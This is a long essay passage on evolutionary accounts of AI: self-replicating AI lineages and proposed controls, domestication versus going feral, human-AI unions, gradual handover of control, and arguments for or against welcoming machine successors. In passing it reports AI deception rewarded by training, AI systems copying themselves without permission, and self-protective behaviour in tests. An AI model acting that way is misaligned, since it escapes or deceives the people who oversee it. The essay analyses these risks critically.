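The three also supply a premise often missing from the succession argument, that machines and people need the same resources. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that an efficient self-copying system will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. This would follow if nothing else stopped the system's growth, but something usually does. Computer viruses have used other people's computers and electricity for decades without threatening the supply of either.

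Cyanobacteria are a better precedent. More than two billion years ago, they released oxygen as a waste product of photosynthesis, which made much of the planet poisonous to earlier forms of life. They had no intelligence and didn't need the same resources as the organisms they poisoned. Even so, many microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen survive today in mud and in animals' guts.

The paper gives three signs that a major transition may have begun. AI systems are becoming more complex, adapters and merged models provide a new kind of heredity, and teams of agents are starting to work as larger units. But according to The Brighter Side of News, the authors consider two conditions unmet. AI does not maintain itself, since people still provide its chips and power, and it does not evolve in an open-ended way beyond the limits developers set. Unless AI can maintain itself, it could become dominant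 in some respects but could not replace people for long.

### Controlling replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose controls on each part of the evolutionary process:

- **Replication:** a person would have to approve any step by which an AI system installs or runs itself somewhere new.
- **Heredity:** developers would record where adapters and merged models came from and review them before use, as if they were genetic material.
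- **Selection:** routine tests would make deception costly, so that deceptive variants did worse than honest ones.

They also want licences, staged releases, outside audits and ways for people to override a system. Above all, they say that human control of AI reproduction must be centralised and complete. Even starting this would be difficult, because anyone can already download, copy and alter the many models that developers have published.

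They insist on complete control because partial control selects for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. That danger is real, but imperfect control can still work. Suppose each rogue program makes ten copies and then stops running, and people delete 95 per cent of the copies. The number of running programs then halves every round, so 1,000 programs would make about 20,000 copies in all before dying out. If one copy in a million has a change that makes it much harder to delete, the chance that one ever appears is only about 2 per cent. With a million programs at the start, about 20 such copies would appear.

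If people deleted fewer than 90 per cent of the copies, the population would grow and resistance would eventually evolve. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it starts early and makes the population shrink. Smallpox, for example, died out even though vaccinators never reached everyone.

### Domesticated, not feral

The paper criticises Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI with domesticated animals. Boudry answered in an online essay, in *Why AI is not about to go feral* (Quillette, 2026), and in the PNAS commentary "Domesticated, not feral" (July 2026). He agrees that AI reproducing without supervision would be dangerous, supports a ban on releasing it, and expects some to escape eventually, but he disputes how soon that will happen and how much harm it would do.

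Boudry questions the link between intelligence and escape by pointing to chess computers, which programmers have been improving for decades. These computers now easily beat every human player and are no harder to control than before. But a chess computer can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes programs and sends messages can act on its surroundings.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had also argued that no single breeder is in charge. A company may select for obedience, but websites may then select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals for whatever gets past filters. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, and that breeders' varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. He blames harmful products on the people who make them for profit or other ends, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. His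 argument describes most AI products fairly, but it is less reassuring about AI that can copy itself without help, because a selfish variant of such AI would need to arise only once.

If some AI did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to hunt down feral AI. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a fungal disease has wiped out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians since the 1970s. Boudry also mentions the large animals that people helped exterminate, but he thinks they are a poor precedent because feral AI would face other AI as well as less intelligent prey.

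### The authors' reply

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, began with the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". They argued that because society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

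In "What Does AI Want?", Boudry answered that precaution can also cause deaths. Several countries, for example, suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine over rare blood clots, although Covid itself caused far more clots. He accepts that a special rule might make sense for catastrophes. The Rio wording already allows for his objection, since a measure that does more harm than good is not cost-effective. The stronger rule in the reply does not, because it is based only on the worst outcome. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-copying AI, though, so they don't need to agree on a principle in that case.

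The second point was that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, or phenotype, and may miss rare but disastrous failures. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Boudry agrees that this is a risk, but repeats that dog breeders managed even though they too had to judge by phenotype. However, a bad litter affects only a few households, whereas millions of copies of an AI model can share the same hidden fault.

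They disagreed more deeply about deception. Müller and colleagues wrote that deception, whether evolved or learned in training, gives AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain further abilities, including reproduction. Boudry replied that language models only imitate the deception in the texts they learned from. Moths whose wings mimic dead leaves have more offspring because they fool birds, but he argued that language models gain no such benefit from deceiving people.

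That is too simple, because training can reward pleasing falsehoods, as OpenAI's flattering model of 2025 showed. Boudry is right that this doesn't show that the model has aims of its own. But a system can still deceive people by imitating a deceptive person, and it could also escape through imitation.

Boudry also wrote that AI systems, left alone, will sit there forever waiting for a question. This is truer of a chatbot than of an agent, which can work for days after someone gives it a task.

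In discussing how soon the danger might arrive, Müller and colleagues cited reports of AI systems copying themselves without permission. They acknowledged that evolution had not caused this copying, but said it could make an ecosystem possible. Besides copying itself, a lineage has to keep obtaining computing time, avoid deletion and pass on useful differences. Researchers have not documented a population of AI systems that does all this outside human control.

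The last dispute was about a metaphor in the April paper, which had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the Covid virus came from a line that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. The authors replied that they meant people had known how animal diseases could reach them and could have regulated the risks more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. Either way, we can't infer from the comparison how close AI is to spreading on its own.

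### When would a system count as evolvable?

Regulators would need a way to tell a breeder scenario from an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, recommend checking five properties:

1. The system can copy itself or start new instances.
2. Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
3. It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its own code or merging with another model.
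4. Some variants do better than others, because of test scores, sales, user engagement or success at avoiding controls.
5. It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser, rented computers or a robot.

Rana and Singh would apply the check to the whole arrangement of models, tools and memory, because a model that never changes may still be part of an agent that rewrites its own instructions as it works. Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry and would not release a system that could rent computers or install itself without supervision. Rana and Singh also want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is.

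The list is useful, but most of its thresholds are prohibitions rather than measurements. Epidemiologists measure the average number of new cases that each case causes, and an outbreak dies out if that number is below one. A similar threshold might suit the first property, using the average number of unsupervised copies that each AI copy makes before someone stops it. In the example of rogue programs, that number was a half.

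### People and AI as one reproducing unit

Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, also starts from the major transitions, but considers union instead of replacement. In 2025 he and the biologist Michael Hochberg argued in PNAS that people and AI could come to function as a single "evolutionary individual" (Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025). This takes more than mutual dependence. Farmers and wheat depend on each other, but a farmer's children can sow anyone's wheat, so the two are not inherited together.

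Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, applies Lewontin's conditions to pairs of people and AI. The pairs must differ from one another and produce new pairs that resemble them in ways that affect their success. Rainey imagines a law that gives every child an AI device and requires the parents' devices to pass on what they have learned from living with the parents. This law alone would make each family's combination of people and software heritable, without anyone having to build AI into eggs or sperm.

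An experiment with bacteria shows how an outside rule can have this effect. Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with a mixture of bacteria, half glowing red and half green, so each mixture looked yellow. Every two days they kept 30 of the mixtures and used two samples from each to start 60 new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, the green bacteria had taken over every mixture after 35 rounds, because they grew faster. When they chose the yellowest mixtures, both kinds survived, because selection among the mixtures overcame the green bacteria's advantage within each one.

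The bacteria still needed someone to choose the mixtures. Rainey expects partners in this position to evolve ways of staying together without help. This happens in a theoretical model, but the experiment did not show it.

Time is a bigger problem for the family device. Suppose half of all families have a kind of AI that leads them to raise 2.2 children on average, while the others raise 2. If children always inherit their parents' kind, the first kind's share rises from 50 to 72 per cent in ten generations, or nearly three hundred years. AI companies replace their models within a year or two. Rainey wrote in 2023 that such transitions were "imminently realizable". The law could take effect quickly, but selection on the pairs would be very slow.

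### The cell as a precedent

Rainey compares the union to the origin of complex cells, when the bacteria that became mitochondria joined another microbe and the two came to reproduce together. Mitochondria now supply the cell with energy, and human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes how people might provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information.

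This would put people in the position of the mitochondria. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, warns that having created AI would give people no protection, because selection acting on the whole does not depend on where the parts came from. People would survive, like Butler's well-kept livestock, but without control over the larger unit. Hochberg says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions.

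The precedent has limits, because the mitochondrion's ancestor could reproduce by itself before the union, while a device depends on people to copy it. People can also exchange a device for a newer one, which a cell can't do with its mitochondria.

In the 2026 paper, Rainey groups AI with other things that a lineage produces from within itself. Some of these, such as duplicated genes, become part of the lineage, while others escape it. One contagious cancer, for example, began in a single dog thousands of years ago and still spreads between dogs when they mate, as a separate, parasitic lineage. By this comparison, union and replacement are two possible outcomes of the same process.

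Rainey describes three routes to a union of people and AI. AI might persist and shape human evolution without reproducing, it might reproduce separately and form partnerships with people, or parents might pass it on to their children. He places today's language models on the first route, which does not produce a new individual unless people and AI also begin to reproduce together.

Businesses might reach this point sooner than families. Firms compete, but they don't usually have offspring. If a firm's AI held its routines, knowledge and methods of training staff, someone could copy the AI to a new office and recruit people to work with it, and the new firm would resemble its parent. This would supply the reproduction that Reydon found missing from many economists' accounts of evolving firms. It would also be faster than human reproduction, because a new office takes months to open, while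 a human generation takes decades. Restaurant chains already copy their operations in a similar way, using manuals. AI could make the copies more faithful, and it could also select staff who follow its instructions.

### Why today's AI does not qualify

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that the combined systems of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. At present they mostly do not. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so the pairs vary less than the people in them. Children usually get whatever product is current. Parents sometimes hand down a phone with their apps and accounts on it, as Rainey notes, but the child can replace everything within a week. People can also still have children without AI.

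Biologists test for heredity by swapping eggs between birds' nests, and a similar swap could test whether families pass on a distinctive kind of AI. If they do, children given another family's AI should resemble their parents less in some trait that affects how many children they later have themselves. Nobody has reported such an effect.

Even if a union did reproduce, it might not have a single mind. An oak tree, for example, is one individual but has no mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a single mind would require.

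### Handing over control step by step

Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, gives an account that does not depend on rogue copies or joint reproduction. It begins with instrumental convergence, an older theory developed by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. According to this theory, an AI with almost any final goal would have reasons to protect itself, gather resources and improve its abilities, because these help to achieve most goals. Estep replies that today's language models have no final goal, but take on their users' passing goals and hold them "as a river contains water".

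But the companies that own the models already do what the theory expected the models to do. They guard them against theft and interference, buy chips and electricity for them, and use each one to help build a better one. Estep argues as follows:

1. Companies protect, supply and improve their AI because they want it to be useful.
2. The AI helps with this work, which speeds up its improvement.
3. People therefore delegate more, and move from doing the work to reviewing it.
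4. Eventually the AI produces more than people can review, or work that they can't understand.
5. Most of the control has then passed to the AI, though nobody decided that it should and the AI did not seize it.

Estep compares this to a car with controls for both a person and a computer. The computer learns from everything the driver does and gradually takes over, until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

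Estep's main evidence comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company adopted before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. This is a striking change, but a system can write code without deciding what to build. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into processor instructions, have written nearly all such instructions for decades without taking control of anything. AI differs from a compiler because it makes choices that people's instructions leave open, so the number of those choices that nobody reviews would be a better measure of its control than the number of lines it writes.

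Estep also predicts that the drive to protect and expand AI will move from the companies into the AI itself. The evidence for this is much weaker, and Estep thinks the self-protective behaviour seen in tests so far is probably imitation. But AI could become dominant, in the sense of controlling what happens, without this drive. If people follow a system's decisions because they can no longer make those decisions well themselves, the system is in control whether or not it has such a drive.

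Estep recommends that people keep merging with AI, and that rival AI systems merge into one to end the competition between them. Estep uses "merging" more loosely than Rainey does, and counts the training of language models on human writing as an early stage. Joining all AI into a single system might stop an arms race, but it would also remove every rival that could restrain that system if it turned out badly.

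### What each account predicts

Parts of all these accounts could be true at once, but they predict different observations:

| Account | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues: AI evolves in an ecosystem | Unsupervised copies multiply, and later ones are harder to delete than earlier ones |
| Boudry: AI stays domesticated | AI becomes more capable without becoming less obedient, and escaped copies remain a nuisance like computer viruses |
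| Rainey: people and AI form one unit | Families or firms pass on their own AI, and some multiply faster because of it |
| Estep: people hand over control | People review fewer decisions each year and find it harder to take them back, though the AI does nothing hostile |

The growing share of code that AI writes fits both Boudry's account and Estep's, since an obedient tool and a gradual successor would both get more work. Watching what happens when people try to take the work back would be more informative. If a company withdrew a model that did much of its work, Boudry would expect the model to stop when told to, and Estep could accept that. But if the company had to give the work to another model because nobody on its staff could still do it, that would support Estep.

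## Whether a direction in evolution gives a reason to welcome successors, 1893–2026

Boudry, Rainey and Estep disagree about what will happen, but even a correct forecast wouldn't settle whether people should welcome the result. Some writers think the direction of evolution can settle it. Their reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Evolution tends towards X.
2. Therefore X is good.
3. Therefore we should help X along.

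X could be complexity, intelligence or machines. The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed a gap in arguments of this kind more than a century before the *Origin*. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morality suddenly move from what is the case to what ought to be, without explaining how one follows from the other.

One could argue from a direction in evolution to a reason to welcome successors by adding the premise that whatever evolution tends towards is good, but this premise is hard to believe. More than 99 per cent of the species that have ever lived are extinct, yet few people feel a duty to drive the rest to extinction. Even when something is good, there isn't always a duty to promote it; it might be good for a friend to win a prize, but that wouldn't justify bribing the judges.

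People often leave such premises unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unstated, compared with about 9 per cent of their factual ones. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about whether AI could drive people extinct, but both assume that extinction would be unacceptable. This shared assumption does no harm in their debate, but people who would welcome machine successors may not accept it.

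### Thomas Huxley's garden

In his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics", the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender, argued against basing morality on evolution. Some of his contemporaries wanted to do so because moral feelings had evolved. Huxley agreed that they had, but pointed out that immoral feelings had evolved too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he said. Learning how kindness and cruelty evolved therefore gives nobody a reason to prefer kindness.

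Huxley also blamed the word "fittest", which people tend to hear as "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. They would survive the cold better than oak trees without being better in any other respect.

In an introduction he added in 1894, Huxley compared society to a garden. A gardener protects plants that would lose to weeds outside the wall, and people can similarly protect those who would lose an unrestricted struggle. He concluded that moral progress depends on combating the "cosmic process", his name for evolution and the struggle that goes with it.

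The American philosopher John Dewey objected in 1898 that gardeners are part of nature too. Huxley had already conceded this in a note, where he compared morality to the governor of a steam engine, which is part of the engine and restrains the rest of it. This weakens Huxley's picture of a war between morality and nature, but it doesn't weaken his main point, because if the gardener and the weeds are equally natural, being natural can't be what makes gardening right.

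### Moore's criticism of Spencer

Herbert Spencer thought that progress was a law of nature and that more evolved conduct was better. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore criticised this view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether a more evolved society is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people who understand both terms can seriously wonder whether a more evolved society is good, so Moore concluded that the terms mean different things. He called it the "naturalistic fallacy" to identify goodness with some other property, such as being pleasant or highly evolved.

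Hume objected to a step in an argument, while Moore objected to a definition. If a writer defines "good" as "more evolved", conclusions about goodness follow logically from facts about evolution, so Hume's objection wouldn't apply, but Moore would reject the definition. A writer who argues, without defining "good", that we ought to help machines because they are coming makes the mistake Hume noticed but may not make the one Moore described.

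Moore was not sure that Spencer had committed the fallacy, because Spencer also argued that more evolved conduct produces more pleasure. On that reading, being more evolved is only a sign that something is good. Moore replied that we would have to know what is good before we could check whether the sign was reliable. Anyone who cites evolution as evidence that machines would be better than people would also have to know what is good first.

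Moore's test would have wrongly ruled out that water is H₂O, because people could once understand the word "water" and still seriously wonder whether it was. Perhaps goodness will also turn out to be a natural property that nobody would recognise from the word's meaning. However, chemists could split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and nobody has comparable evidence that being more evolved is what makes things good.

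### Julian Huxley and John Stewart

Fifty years after T. H. Huxley's lecture, his grandson Julian gave one in the same series and tried to connect ethics with evolution, which his grandfather had separated. In "Evolutionary Ethics" (1943), Julian Huxley agreed that much of what evolution produces is not good. But he thought one trend was progress, the growth of organisms' control over their surroundings and independence from them. He believed that only people could continue it, because they evolve through culture and can choose their purposes. He concluded that it is right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake.

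This is more humane than Spencer's theory, and it led Huxley to defend the individual against the state. But Huxley's argument depends mostly on its reference to what people value. A tapeworm that evolves a way to live in a new host also realises a new possibility, and Huxley needs human values to explain why that doesn't count for much. Knowledge and friendship would be just as good if evolution had always made organisms simpler. His ethics also doesn't give people a permanent position. If machines could continue the trend better than people, he would have to decide whether the machines' achievements were worth valuing, and he couldn't decide that from the trend.

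Stewart (2000) argues in *Evolution's Arrow* that evolution produces cooperation on ever larger scales and makes living things better at adapting. The molecules that cooperated in early cells were about a millionth of a metre apart, whereas trade now connects people up to 12 million metres apart. He thinks knowing about these trends has a practical use because people who understand them can plan for them, while organisms that evolve blindly are like someone driving blindfolded through heavy traffic.

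Stewart distinguishes evolutionary progress from progress in human terms. An animal that gets more food by terrorising its neighbours becomes more competitive, but most people wouldn't call that an improvement. Nation states replaced tribal societies over most of the planet, though he suggests that members of the tribes may have been happier. He advises people to find out what will succeed in future evolution and change accordingly. This advice is easiest to defend if it applies only to people who want humanity to take part in that evolution.

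That kind of advice avoids Hume's objection because the wish supplies the missing premise. A forecast of rain gives people a reason to take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but it doesn't make them want to stay dry. Likewise, someone who would prefer a happy tribe to a successful empire could use Stewart's knowledge to resist the trend. Stewart also wants to keep humanity from going extinct as the dinosaurs did, so if machines were about to replace people, his advice would be about how to avoid it. This kind of advice also depends on the forecast being right, and Stewart acknowledges that most evolutionary thinkers reject his forecast.

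### Sutton's case for succession

Journalists call people who would welcome machine successors "AI successionists". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), quoted in Torres's *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), defines them as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and think it wrong to keep the machines down, even if humans go extinct. Torres adds that many people who reject this view still want transformed or uploaded humans to replace the present species.

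The most eminent successionist is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for work on reinforcement learning. In 2023 he said that "we should not resist succession", according to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. He has combined three arguments that people often conflate: that succession is inevitable, that the universe is heading toward it, and that machines could carry on what matters about people.

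He argued for inevitability in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

- No government or organisation decides for the whole world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent things gain resources and power.

Countries can stop some technologies without a world government. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely succeeded. AI would be harder to restrict, because it is more profitable and easier to hide. Sutton's claim about intelligence and power is too simple, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. It is more plausible when the difference in intelligence is very large, as it is between people and chimpanzees.

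In the same interview, Sutton divided the history of the universe into stages. Dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. He thought people should be proud of bringing about the latest stage. But a stage isn't better, or a reason for pride, just because it comes later. For example, the Sun will probably swallow the Earth in several billion years.

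Sutton's remaining argument, which he gave to Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), is that humanity's understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he said. This argument doesn't depend on evolution having a direction, but it does depend on the machines being conscious. If they weren't, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios, the understanding might continue with nobody to enjoy it.

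### The will of the universe

Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, argued from physics that people have a duty to help civilisation use energy on ever larger scales. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", and another anonymous writer set out its principles that July. They drew on Jeremy England's work for the idea that matter tends to organise itself to capture and use more free energy, and they saw intelligence and markets as continuations of this tendency. They described helping civilisation in this way as following the "will of the universe", and said the movement had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

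England's equations don't establish such a general tendency. Even if they did, the universe would not have a will, and the tendency alone would not oblige anyone to further it, just as heat's tendency to escape from houses in winter doesn't make it wrong to insulate a loft.

Verdon and other supporters have also argued that more energy and faster growth would benefit people. This is a much better argument, since poor countries need electricity for hospitals and factories. But it supports growth only because growth benefits people, so it could not justify growth that replaced them.

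### Did people evolve to build AI?

Ginevra Lily Davis writes in Arena's *The Silicon Man* that "man evolved to mine the silicon." She compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do. Davis argues that things can have a purpose without a designer, as a finch's beak is for cracking nuts. Building superintelligence could be humanity's purpose in the same sense, she argues, because it may be the most important thing people ever do.

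The comparison fails because a finch's beak got its function by helping earlier finches breed, whereas no human ancestor had more children because of building a superintelligence. If people do build one, that will be an effect of their intelligence, but not necessarily its purpose, however large the effect.

Davis takes another difficulty from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If people learned that aliens had bred them for food, they would know their purpose, but they wouldn't embrace it. So Davis says a purpose should also be grand, relate to people's daily lives and be good. She thinks superintelligence could qualify, because it learns from what people have written and might discover a meaning in the universe that people are too limited to find. That is a hope about what the machines would do, and evolution provides no evidence for it.

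### Shiller's defence of replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller made the case without relying on evolution at all. In "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017), he argued roughly as follows:

1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. We may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose.
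3. Such creatures could have much better lives than people do.
4. They would need resources that people would otherwise use.
5. We should therefore bring about our own extinction, so that the creatures can have those resources.

Extinction would not require killing anyone, because a population that stops having children disappears in little more than a century. The argument would be equally strong if evolution had no direction, or if it usually made minds simpler.

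It does depend on the creatures being conscious. Suppose the same resources could support lives worth 5 units to people or 8 units to artificial creatures. If the creatures' lives are worth nothing unless they are conscious, replacement has the higher expected value only if the probability that they are conscious is more than 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. Nobody knows how to estimate that probability so precisely, and a mistake would be permanent.

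The loss to people may not be small either, since many would regard giving up children as terrible. There may also be enough resources for both groups to survive. Machines can operate without air or soil, so they could use sunlight in space that people cannot use.

Some philosophers would reject Shiller's starting point. They think we have no duty to create happy beings, because a creature that never exists doesn't miss anything. The objection is serious, but it applies equally to human children who are never born, so it can't by itself explain why humanity ought to continue.

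### What inevitability and victory can justify

People can refuse to help bring about succession if their help makes a difference, and nobody needs to help if it will happen whatever people do. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people hold this view because the replacement seems inevitable to them, whether or not they think it is good.

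Inevitability can still affect what people should do. It makes sense to save for retirement because nobody can avoid growing old, and someone who thinks machine successors are unavoidable could reasonably try to make them kind. But inevitability is no reason to hurry their arrival, since a delay of fifty years would let most adults now alive finish their lives first.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, appealed to both nature and competition. At a party in 2015 he called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an account in which Page wanted to leave digital minds unrestrained and "let the best minds win". T. H. Huxley's example of lichens is a good answer, because winning a competition doesn't show that the winner is best in any other sense. Digital minds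 might win by being ruthless or by copying themselves quickly.

Victory still has some relevance. A society that can't defend itself can't protect anything else it values, and intelligence and cooperation often help the winners. But if those two qualities make a successor worth having, we can look for them directly, before anyone has been displaced.

### The claims of people now alive

Even a worthy successor would not have a right to take people's place, just as a happier family would not have a right to take your house. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to play "dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks where most people's consent comes into plans for an AI to take charge, even if the AI is benevolent and everyone survives.

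This reply gives a reason to object to killing people, impoverishing them or ruling them without their agreement. It is less useful against a gradual replacement in which each generation freely chooses to have fewer children. Anyone who objects to that must argue that humanity's survival matters apart from individual rights. They might value it because it continues projects and traditions, though Sutton could answer that machines might continue some of those.

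Page has reportedly called attempts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist". Philosophers use the word for giving a creature's interests less weight merely because of its species, and many regard this as a prejudice like racism. The charge has some force, because if a machine could suffer, we shouldn't ignore its pain merely because it is made of silicon, just as we shouldn't ignore a dog's pain merely because it is a dog.

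But giving machines equal consideration would not justify replacing people with them. We don't let a hospital kill a patient to make room for someone who would enjoy life more, and the same rule could apply to people and machines. Refusing to be replaced would be speciesist only if people denied machines a protection they claimed for themselves.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended some partiality towards people. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. He thought that a person could reasonably side with humanity anyway, much as people are loyal to their families. Racists have made similar appeals to loyalty, which weakens this defence. Williams thought the cases were different, but his readers still need a reason why loyalty should extend to the whole species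 and no further. If machines became friends and members of families, loyalty might extend to some of them as well.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued over a less extreme question, how far people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees at Anthropic expect people to give authority to superintelligent systems and think people should do so in many cases. Supporters argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing its decisions would be irrational or even unethical. They compare it to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers.

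Mills connected this view with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

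Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should never give up self-determination or legitimacy for efficiency or security. He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report.

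Commentators disagreed about how much Amodei's denial meant. Mowshowitz (*Being Against Handoverism*, 2026) found it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but thought no AI company had a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence. Williams (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026) thought it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

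The distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear when AI does a single task, such as driving a car to a destination the passenger chooses. It is less clear when AI does thousands of tasks whose results people can't judge, which is how Estep expects control to pass to machines. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar worry that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

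Evolutionary reasoning plays almost no part in the dispute over handing decisions to AI. Supporters appeal to AI's competence and safety, and opponents to democracy and self-determination. Elon Musk repeated that superintelligence would make people "like pet Labradors", much as Butler had predicted in 1863, but this is a forecast, not a reason to welcome superintelligence. The clearest appeal to a purpose came from an opponent, Maryland's governor Wes Moore, who cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots.

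Ball conceded in his lecture that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, many principles of liberalism might have to go. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" came closest to an argument from selection. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, roon wrote that betting on powerful AI had been "the single most important predictor of success" for organisations in recent decades, and that organisations come to serve its arrival whatever their original goals. Butler made a similar point about people who fall behind because they neglect machinery. Competition of this kind might explain why a handover would happen despite everyone's objections, but it gives nobody a reason to want one. The pattern can also look stronger than it is if we remember only the winners. Several companies that built computers especially for AI in the 1980s failed when their market collapsed.
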